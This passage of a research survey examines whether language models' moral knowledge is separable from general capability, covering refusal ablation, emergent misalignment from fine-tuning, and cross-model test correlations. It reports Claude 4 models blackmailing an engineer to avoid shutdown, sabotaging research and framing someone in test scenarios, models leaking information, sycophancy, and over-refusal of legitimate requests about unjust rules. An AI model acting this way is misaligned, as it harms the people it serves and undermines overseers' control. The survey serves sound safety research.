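Reblitz-Richardson tested this more directly by disrupting refusal in three of the models and then asking them to judge 48 moral scenarios. The test excluded GPT-OSS because the same intervention did not cleanly stop it from refusing.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Accuracy of moral judgment, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 57.5%, 0% | 0.75, 0.79 |
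| Qwen2.5 | 100%, 0% | 0.875, 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1 | 90%, 47.5% | 0.75, 0.604 |

OLMo-3 stopped refusing these requests altogether but judged moral cases about as well as before. Qwen got three more scenarios wrong, which was within the range of random controls. So these two models could still make moral judgments after losing their tendency to refuse.

Llama got seven more scenarios wrong, although it still refused nearly half of the harmful requests. Random disruptions of the same size left its accuracy at 0.747 on average, so general damage does not explain the drop. If each scenario had two possible answers, Llama lost more than half of its above-chance accuracy. A milder intervention lowered its accuracy by 0.083 while it still refused 90% of harmful requests, so someone who watched only for refusals would have missed the change.

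The loss in Llama makes OLMo-3's stable score more credible because it shows that the test can detect a loss. If no model had got worse, the test might have been too easy or too crude. Llama's loss also fits the transfer experiment, where its refusals used more moral content than the other models' did, so disrupting them would disrupt some of that content too. But the models also differ in training data and design, and three models are too few to determine which difference is responsible.

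The contrast between the models is only partly reliable because there were just 48 scenarios. Llama's drop of 0.146 had a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.25. If the changes in the other two models are about as uncertain, Llama's change differs from OLMo-3's by roughly 2.7 standard errors but from Qwen's by only 1.2, so Qwen may have lost some moral judgment too.

The study's evidence about comprehension is weaker still. After the models stopped refusing, a probe could still identify moral content with 100% accuracy in all three. But it had also scored 100% at every stage of OLMo-3's training, so the task was easy enough that a substantial loss of comprehension might not have lowered the score. The probe's readings also barely correlated with OLMo-3's judgments of cases (0.05 in the finished model).

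To complete a double dissociation, researchers would have to impair moral judgment without affecting refusal. In a separate experiment with 120 moral questions and 100 harmful requests, Reblitz-Richardson disrupted OLMo-3's direction for moral judgment. Accuracy on the questions went from 0.742 to 0.758, so the disruption did not measurably impair judgment. But the model refused twelve more of the requests, while random disruptions did not change the number of refusals. Judgment and refusal may therefore be less separate in OLMo-3 than the other results suggest, unless the disruption also happened to affect something close to refusal.

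#### Evidence that harm recognition can suffer too

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made separate lesions for producing harmful content, refusing, recognising harmful requests and explaining why they are harmful. In the three models where they tried to locate refusal, it depended on a small part of the network.

Their refusal lesions damaged moral understanding more than Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a larger relative of the Qwen model above, after two different lesions. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

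| Measure | Undamaged | First refusal lesion | Second refusal lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 63% | 18% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Quality of explanations, out of 5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 69% | 69% | 64% |

The model got much worse at recognising harm but kept most of its factual knowledge, which is close to a single dissociation between values knowledge and general capability. Some of its explanations were absurd. After the second lesion, for example, it wrote that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

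The drop in recognition is harder to interpret, because a model that has become less likely to answer "yes" will also miss harmful requests. After the lesion that targeted recognition, Qwen called almost no request harmful, yet its explanations of why requests were harmful still scored 4.5, so it clearly retained some knowledge of harm. The prompts for those explanations had already stated that the requests were harmful, so it might have been able to explain a harm it could no longer spot. Llama-3.1-8B instead became more likely to answer "yes" after the refusal lesions. It still recognised 99% of harmful requests, but it also called 39% or 63% of harmless ones harmful, depending on the lesion, up from 2%.

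Orgad and colleagues also report a double dissociation between refusing and producing harmful content. One lesion reduced refusals but left the model able to write harmful answers, while another reduced harmful answers but left the model able to refuse. A single change in willingness to comply could explain this pattern, but not why the second lesion kept harmful output low even when the model was unable to refuse. Refusing and producing harmful content are both forms of conduct, so the result isn't evidence that knowledge of values and general capability are separable. It does show that damage to conduct can spread to ordinary requests. After the second lesion, Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about financial advice, compared with 2% before.

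### When moral content and refusal develop

If refusal is largely separate from moral judgment in some models, training may be the reason. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo-3, releases copies of the model from many points in training, and Reblitz-Richardson compared 25 of them.

The moral directions formed early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, their cosine similarity with their form at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. The first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, lowered their cosine similarity with the pretrained version to 0.757, a turn of about 40 degrees. It stayed there through the later stages.

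The base model had only a weak forerunner of refusal. Its activity differed between harmful and harmless requests, but the direction of this difference had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction in the finished model, about twice what a matched random comparison would give. The cosine barely changed over the last part of pretraining, so refusal was not gradually taking shape before post-training.

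Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.999, which compares two points in pretraining, with 0.155, which compares the base model with the post-trained one. Contrasting 0.757 with 0.155 is fairer, and the gap is still large. The format may account for part of that gap, because the study measured refusal at a token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, and a base model has had little or no practice replying as an assistant.

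Work on other models supports the same conclusion. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of models and found that the direction for whether a statement is true was very similar in both. The refusal direction was different, and the base model's refusal direction had limited effect when transferred to the post-trained model.

Later training may also create some of the separation that lesion studies find. Orgad and colleagues applied their lesion for harmful content to OLMo-3 at successive stages of training, allowing TriviaQA accuracy to fall by at most ten points. With refusal disabled, the lesion reduced harmful output by 38.5% after the first stage of post-training and by 94.1% after the next, in which the model learns to prefer some answers to others. The parts that matter most for harmful output had become easier to damage without damaging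 factual knowledge. A dissociation in a finished model is therefore not evidence that its abilities were separate when it first learned them.

### Refusing to help with unjust rules

Studies that disrupt refusal test whether moral judgment can survive without it. Researchers can also test whether undamaged models refuse when moral judgment would favour helping. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) does this with unjust and absurd rules. Its 1,290 requests to get round a rule include one from a journalist who wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

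Some of the rules came from an authority with no right to make them. Others were unjust, pointless, unfairly applied, or reasonable in general but wrong to enforce in the user's circumstances. A pointless rule might make residents sort their recycling into five categories when everything goes to the same landfill. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. The control requests concerned fair rules. A language model wrote the cases, and automatic checks removed any in which a reasonable person could defend the supposedly bad rule.

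Pattison and colleagues gave the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, then classified each answer without being told which model wrote it. An answer counted as help only if the user could act on it, so sympathy or advice to file a complaint counted as a refusal.

The models refused 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. Answering many of the requests required information that other people could use to cause harm, which might justify a refusal. But the models refused 59.6% of the requests that needed no such information.

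Models from different companies differed greatly. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of them, but also with 33.5% of the controls. Claude and Gemini did best, but no model both helped with most of the requests about bad rules and refused nearly all the controls.

In 57.5% of the cases about bad rules, the answer considered whether the rule deserved to be followed. More than half of the refusals did so. Pattison and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the problem with a rule and refuse anyway. This goes beyond their evidence, because answers counted as considering whether the rule deserved to be followed even if they sided with the rule. Two people who checked a sample of GPT-5.4's classifications also found that it credited models with such reasoning too often.

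Lazar attributes the refusals to post-training, and suspects that GPT models refuse because of OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. The GPT results fit his view. Small and large versions helped at nearly the same low rate, and letting a model reason before answering made almost no difference (9.7% with reasoning and 9.9% without). If the refusals came from a lack of ability, larger size and reasoning should have raised that rate.

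The test would provide better evidence if researchers also described each rule to the same model in a separate conversation, without requesting help, and asked whether the rule deserves to be followed. If the model condemned the censorship law in that conversation but refused to help the journalist, its conduct would not match its judgment of the same case.

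## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

In fine-tuning, researchers train a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, without choosing which neurons or directions to change. The change spreads through the network, so it resembles diffuse brain damage more than a stroke. Its effects are also harder to interpret than a lesion's, because training can add habits as well as remove abilities. If a model's answers endorse cruelty after fine-tuning, the training may have removed its knowledge that cruelty is wrong, or may only have taught it to give bad answers.

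A common method of fine-tuning, LoRA, shows how the second could happen. It keeps the original weights *W* fixed and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here *s* is a fixed scale, and *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices whose product is the same size as *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow matrices have a width of 32, together they contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% as many as *W*. Subtracting the addition restores the original model exactly, so the weights behind the old answers are still there, although the addition may cancel their effect.

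### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", using "misaligned" for answers that are, for example, malicious, deceptive or hostile to people.

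*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice from each field made GPT-4o misaligned to a similar degree, and more misaligned than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

Training a model on insecure code can have a small effect on how often it gives misaligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the original model gave none, and the rate after training was between 1.75% and 5.25% across six measurements. For four of the six, the uncertainty interval reached zero. The answers stayed coherent, scoring 93 to 95 out of 100 after training and 93 before. But coherence is only a minimal check on general capability, since a model can lose the ability to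 do algebra and still write sensible paragraphs.

Fine-tuning a model on bad code can lead it to give bad advice about life. One explanation is that post-training makes one of the model's many possible characters dominant, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes a worse one dominant instead. Using sparse autoencoders, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a feature for toxic characters that predicts misalignment and can be used to control it. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice shifted in nearly the same direction.

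If this explanation is right, the models probably still have their knowledge of values, just as an actor who starts playing murderers still knows that murder is wrong. But the explanation only covers what produces the harmful answers, so researchers would have to test the models' moral judgment to confirm that the knowledge is intact.

### Training a model to say what it does not believe

The training data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The answers were sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid at the mildest level and have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the worst.

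The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four fields, the less the original model had believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. However, the least believable answers were also the most absurd, so this experiment can't separate the effects of disbelief and absurdity.

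Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also checked what the fine-tuned models still believed, and the answer depended on how they measured it.

| Measure | Result after training on very wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Answers in the model's own words | As wrong as the training answers |
| Probabilities for six written options | Still favoured the true answer |
| Truthfulness probe | Barely distinguished the trained kind of error from the truth |

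They call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

Whether general capability appears to survive fine-tuning also depends on the test. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell modestly in some of the trivia runs and otherwise held up. But the models trained on bad mathematics got new problems wrong when they had to write out solutions. A researcher who used only written problems would report that these models had lost their mathematical ability, while one who used only multiple-choice questions would report that they had kept it. A model can therefore retain mathematical knowledge without applying it, just as it can retain moral knowledge without acting on it.

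#### One false fact at a time

In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught each model a single falsehood, for example that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union. They prepared two sets of training answers for each of twelve facts. They generated one set by telling a model to answer incorrectly and never admit it, and the other by giving it a coherent story in which the false claim was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training, so the fine-tuned models saw only questions and answers.

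The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, although both sets taught the same falsehood. Among models trained on the first set, those whose probe readings still favoured the truth were the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 excluding one exception, a falsehood about Pluto.

This is better evidence that disbelief matters, because both sets contain the same false claim. But the wording differed enough that a simple word-counting program could tell the sets apart, so the models may have picked up traces of deliberate lying in the first set.

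The probe results from the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. The probe separated truth from falsehood worst in the most misaligned models of the first experiment, but best in the most misaligned models of the second. A model's surviving belief in the truth may contribute to its misalignment, but the probe's measurement of that belief does not explain both results.

### Is the moral knowledge lost or unused?

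These studies tested factual beliefs and behavior. None reports whether the misaligned models could still judge clear moral cases, but some of the results are relevant to that question.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues gave 1,140 MMLU questions to models that had learned a falsehood about either Brexit or German cannabis law. The total score stayed within about one point of the original, or about 11 questions. Two of MMLU's 57 subjects, moral disputes and moral scenarios, are about morality, so 40 of the questions were about morality if the researchers drew equally from every subject. Unless the models improved in other subjects, accuracy on those 40 fell by no more than about 28 points. A collapse in moral knowledge is therefore unlikely, but a substantial loss is possible. Separate scores for the two moral subjects would show how much accuracy changed.

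The same models lost some general capability. On a test of following detailed instructions about how to write an answer, they scored five to eight points lower than models trained on the true version of the fact.

The ease of reversing misalignment is better evidence that moral knowledge survives. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers, then on correct answers to the same questions. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1, the largest model's harmfulness rose to 0.80 after the wrong answers and fell to 0.18 after the correct ones. Correct trivia can't teach a model that it is wrong to encourage violence, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to answer harmlessly.

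The largest model may have kept only a habit of refusing, since refusal and moral judgment are partly separate in some models. The two smaller models recovered less well. Across all three sizes, average harmfulness was 0.71 after the wrong answers and 0.43 after the correct ones.

A direct test would have to allow for a model that has learned to answer incorrectly. Suppose such a model judges 200 clear moral cases, each with two possible answers, and gets only 20% right. A model that had lost its moral knowledge would guess and get about 50% right. To be wrong so consistently, the model must still be able to distinguish right acts from wrong ones, or at least detect something correlated with the difference, such as how pleasant the acts are to read about. A researcher could also ask the model what most people would think of each act. A model that calls theft acceptable but correctly predicts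 that most people would condemn it has kept its knowledge of the norm.

### How misaligned models describe themselves

Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to describe themselves. They repeated the experiment by fine-tuning the models on insecure code instead of wrong trivia, and then on secure code. The scores below are averaged across the three model sizes, and higher scores are worse. The first row uses only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt.

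| Measure | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Choice of harmful options in hypothetical situations | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Rating of itself as harmful | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

All three measures rose and fell together, and across 15 models the correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. The models therefore had some access to how their behavior had changed, although nobody had shown them examples of their own bad answers. But self-ratings did not reliably show how well a model had recovered. After training on correct trivia, the average self-rating was only 0.14, while the answers remained far more harmful than those of the original models, which scored 0.07.

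The models also filled in a questionnaire about how much they cared about equality, loyalty and other moral concerns. After fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers, their responses moved away from the original models' values. After fine-tuning on insecure code, they expressed those values more strongly, even though they had become more harmful. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies partly to ambiguous statements in the questionnaire.

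This questionnaire, like the one in the steering experiments, has no right answers, so even a more reliable version would not test knowledge of values. A con artist who honestly says that fairness doesn't matter to them may understand it very well, and a model may describe itself as caring but misjudge who is to blame for an accident.

A model seems to need some idea of what harm is to call itself harmful, so the self-ratings are evidence that the misaligned models had kept that idea. The evidence is weak because, as Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge, describing itself as misaligned may be just another behaviour a model learns, without examining itself. To test moral knowledge, researchers would have to ask about other people's acts, using cases with clear answers.

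### Training on reasons

Other researchers have used further training to improve how models behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In tests with fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they recognised the norm they were breaking. One model that chose blackmail wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", though it also called the matter an "ethical gray area", so its judgment was not entirely sound. Conduct also depended on the model's role. In the research test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though changing the name can't have removed any knowledge.

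Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved across the three tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
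| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour helped only a little until the examples included good reasons. The most efficient training used examples of the AI advising a user who faced a dilemma, even though the AI did not face the dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

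These results fit the idea that the model already knew the relevant norms and had to learn to apply them to its own choices. But the training may also have improved its moral judgment, since the model had previously treated blackmail as a grey area. Testing the model on moral cases about other people, before and after training, would help separate these explanations.

Kutasov and colleagues did try to add knowledge, by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In the best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But some models had trained on more documents than others, which could explain both better recall and less blackmail without either causing the other.

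The models could also know what the constitution says without accepting it. Their answers about what Claude thinks differed from their answers about what they themselves think. Later training with rewards improved their recall of the constitution but not their answers to open-ended questions about values.

Kutasov and colleagues report how the training affected behavior and knowledge of the constitution, but they don't report its effects on mathematics or coding, so their results don't show whether it affected general capability.

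They also found that training on dilemmas like those in one test improved scores on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated audit, where the advice did better. Conduct in one setting is therefore an unreliable sign of a general change in values. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

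#### Concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to add a single value to a language model and checked for side effects. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on about 3,000 artificial documents, such as institutional reports, that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making, and another on questions about animals with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

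The models were scored with ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations that affect animals. Another model grades each answer on criteria such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests ways to reduce harm.

| Ordinary examples since the animal training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

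The model trained on documents started with a large advantage but lost it after training on 5,000 ordinary examples. Part of the advantage may have come from quantity, since that model's document data had about 27 times as many tokens about compassion.

Losing the advantage doesn't clearly show that the model forgot anything. The copy trained on questions and answers gained about 11 points on ANIMA from examples unrelated to animals, so the score partly measures how well a model answers questions in general. Models also score higher if they bring up animals unprompted. A model that stopped mentioning animals might still say, if asked, that hurting them is wrong.

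Models trained on documents about animals also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density. The training did not significantly change scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, or on tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and resistance to harmful requests. A value can therefore become much more prominent in a model's answers without a detectable change in this one measure of general capability. These results do not show whether mathematics and coding ability changed, or what would happen if training removed knowledge instead of adding a concern.

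### Taking moral content out of training

The closest test of whether knowledge of values is separable from general capability would be to keep moral content out of a model's training, or remove that content's effects later, and then measure both the model's moral judgment and its general capability. None of these fine-tuning studies did this.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the pretraining data of four models, but only the text about AI. One model was pretrained with that text filtered out. Later fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports made all four misaligned, so emergent misalignment probably doesn't require stories about evil machines. But the filtered model could still learn about cruelty and fairness from the rest of its data, so the experiment didn't test the effect of removing moral knowledge.

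Removing knowledge of values from pretraining data would be difficult because moral content is so widespread. A news report about a burglary contains some, as does any sentence with the word "cruel". Filtering out all such text would also remove much of what a model learns about people's beliefs and intentions, and the model might then fail moral cases because it couldn't understand them. Researchers could instead keep the events and remove only the evaluations. In a story where Mia finds a wallet and keeps it, they would cut any mention of her feeling guilty or her friends blaming her.

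Researchers would need to compare a model trained without text about values with one trained without an equal amount of other text, such as remarks about what things cost. Both models would judge clear moral cases, answer factual questions about the same stories, and take tests of mathematics and coding. If only the first model did badly, and only on the moral judgments, that would be a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require a third model, trained without arithmetic, to do worse than the first at sums and better at judging the moral cases.

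Filtering the training data from the start would resemble brain damage in infancy, because the model would never learn the missing material. A method from Anthropic might allow something closer to an adult injury. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both useful and harmful applications, to modules that researchers can switch on or off. If the same method worked for moral evaluations, researchers could give one model every test with the module on and off. Success would show that training can make knowledge of values separable, but not that it is separate in an ordinary model.

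Unlearning, which means training a finished model until it no longer shows some piece of knowledge, takes less compute. But the model may still have that knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, models stated falsehoods while their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth, so researchers would have to test moral judgment in several formats. They could also retrain the model on a few judgments about theft and see whether its judgments about cruelty come back. If they did, the model had probably not lost its knowledge of cruelty. Similarly, 800 correct trivia answers were enough to restore most of the largest GPT-4.1 model's good conduct, so it had evidently kept what it needed to answer harmlessly.

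## How moral test scores track general ability across models

In lesion, steering and fine-tuning studies, researchers change a model and compare it with the original. They can also give many unmodified models the same tests and see whether the ones that do well in mathematics and science also do well on moral questions. A model's pattern of scores across many tests is called its capability profile. If some models were excellent at mathematics and poor at moral judgment, and others were the reverse, the two abilities would look separable.

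### What a correlation can show

Most of these studies report a rank correlation, which compares how two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Two abilities can be highly correlated without sharing a mechanism. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age, though neither depends on the other. Language models similarly get better at almost everything as companies make them larger and train them on more text. Scores in moral judgment and mathematics could therefore rise together across models even if the two abilities used entirely different neurons.

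A low correlation doesn't prove that two abilities are separate either, because errors of measurement also lower it:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

The reliability of a test is its correlation with a repeat of itself. If the true correlation between the abilities two tests measure is 0.8, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.48. A narrow range of scores also lowers the observed correlation, because when every model gets nearly full marks on a moral test, a few lucky or unlucky answers determine their order.

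Comparing models can still reveal reliable crossovers, which a single resource that helps with both tasks can't explain. But a crossover between models from different companies may only reflect what each company trained for, so it is weaker evidence than a crossover between damaged copies of the same model.

### Moral tests in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared scores on safety and ethics tests with general ability across dozens of models. They worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

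They measured general ability with twelve tests, including MMLU, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After rescaling each test to have the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_j w_j\, z_{ij}$$

Here *z*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is that test's weight. The resulting score accounted for 78.3% of the variation in test scores among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 post-trained chat models. The table gives its rank correlation with several moral tests, as percentages. On these moral tests, higher scores always mean better judgment or conduct.

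| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, overall | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| ETHICS, common sense | 59.6% | 69.3% |
| ETHICS, justice | 68.2% | 50.9% |
| ETHICS, deontology (duties) | 45.9% | 38.8% |
| ETHICS, utilitarianism | 56.6% | 75.0% |
| ETHICS, virtue | 55.9% | 73.5% |
| MoralChoice | 25.8% | 46.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI, avoiding violations | 8.3% | −52.9% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |

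ETHICS tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, so it is mostly a test of values knowledge. In chat models, its overall correlation with the capabilities score is 82.2%, about as high as the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. The correlation for MATH, a set of competition problems, is only 61.5%, although MATH is one of the twelve tests used to calculate the capabilities score. This lower figure does not make mathematics less a part of general capability than ethics is, so the size of a correlation is a poor guide to which abilities are separate.

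A correlation of 82% also allows exceptions. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, nearly one in five pairs of models would rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Some of those reversals could be real, and others could be due to chance.

The lower correlations for justice and deontology could be due to noise, so they don't show that these parts of ethics are more independent of general ability. The overall score correlates more strongly with capability than any of its five parts does, which would happen if each part were noisy and averaging removed some of the noise. With 26 models, an ordinary 95% interval for deontology in chat models runs from about 0% to 68%. That interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when eight of them were different sizes of the same model, Qwen-1.5.

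MoralChoice is uninformative for another reason. Ren and colleagues note that most models scored around 100% on it, so there was little variation for general ability to explain.

The tests that correlated negatively with general ability measure conduct. MACHIAVELLI measures how much harm a model does and how much power it seeks in text adventure games, and the sycophancy test measures whether it repeats the answer a user prefers. More capable chat models did worse on both, although MACHIAVELLI scores hardly varied between models. Ren and colleagues suggest a distinction between ethical knowledge and behavioural tendencies but warn against relying on it without measuring each test's correlation with general ability. The models they tested are now old, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

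### Recognising unsafe behaviour and avoiding it

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures both recognition and conduct in up to 22 models from nine companies, all released in 2024 or 2025. It measures general capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The test closest to values knowledge was R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. It isn't a pure test of values, since spotting some of the risks probably takes technical understanding. The link with general capability depended heavily on how the researchers scored it:

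| R-Judge measure, 20 models | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Unsafe records labelled unsafe | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Safe records labelled safe | 0.16 | 0.07 |

F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. It is misleading here because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labelled everything unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. The last two rows of the table partly reflect how readily a model calls something unsafe, as with the lenient and strict copies in the invented example of reversed association. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of unsafe and safe records that a model labels correctly. A program with a fixed answer scores only 0.5 on it, so 0.71 is the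 best single estimate of the association with general knowledge. By that measure, models with more general knowledge tended to be better at recognising unsafe behaviour.

Conduct did not track general capability the way moral test scores did. Wang and colleagues gave each model 100 decisions to make in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, avoiding these acts had a correlation of −0.44 with general capability, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. When they added 19 newer models, the correlation across all 40 was only −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07.

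Both correlations are uncertain, with 95% intervals of −0.85 to 0.09 for the original panel and −0.54 to 0.22 for the larger one. The change between them could also be due to chance, since its interval ran from −0.25 to 0.78. Comparing two outcomes within the original panel of 20 models gives better evidence. General capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and −0.41 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. So in that panel, good conduct did not improve with capability as task success did. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the customer-service test in the larger panel.

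#### Profiles within the averages

Combining results from different companies hides differences between them. More capable models avoided blackmail and leaks more often among Anthropic's models (correlation 0.71) and OpenAI's (0.59), but less often among Qwen's (−0.90) and Mistral's (−1.00). Each correlation covers only four to eight models, but models with similar general scores also differed widely in conduct between companies. This would fit Lazar's view that post-training largely determines conduct, although Wang and colleagues caution that their data can't show what caused the differences.

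Three profiles show how far recognition and conduct can diverge:

| Model | GPQA | Balanced accuracy on R-Judge | Decisions without blackmail or leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77% | 76% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 85% | 19% |
| Mistral-Large | 44% | 71% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V3 was the best of 18 models at recognising unsafe behaviour in others on R-Judge, but in most of its own decisions it blackmailed someone or leaked information. Like EVR, it judged described cases well but behaved badly. The comparison is loose because R-Judge and the blackmail scenarios involve different acts. To test it properly, researchers would have to ask DeepSeek-V3 to judge the blackmail.

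Across all the models, the ability to recognize safety risks did not clearly predict safe behavior either. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general capability, balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at only 0.04 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

Their figures also include pairs of models in which the one with lower general capability may be better at recognition. GPT-4.1-nano scored 50% on GPQA and 59% on R-Judge, while Mixtral-8x22B scored 33% on GPQA and 70% on R-Judge. Both gaps are larger than expected by chance, given the number of test items. But the 18 models form 153 pairs, and a search through that many will turn up some striking ones, as it did with the random lesions. The GPQA scores also came from the companies, which may have run the test differently.

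A weak model can also appear safe because it fails at harmful tasks. AgentHarm tests agents on harmful multi-step tasks and gives higher safety scores to those that complete less. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of the 18 models, at 0.89, although its balanced accuracy on R-Judge was 52%, hardly better than guessing. Some of its safety score may have come from failed attempts, since these earn the same credit as refusals.

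#### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how well a model recognised safe records on R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. Earlier in the study, when they had tested only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, and they had thought there was a trade-off between the two safety tests.

When two tests are unrelated, the standard error of a rank correlation across *n* models is

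$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

The standard error of a correlation is about 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. A correlation of −0.64 among seven models is therefore only about one and a half standard errors from zero. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Small sets of models can also exaggerate a link with general ability. The correlation between MMLU scores and recognising safe records was 0.85 in the first nine models and 0.16 in all 20.

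### Moral reasoning beside mathematics and coding

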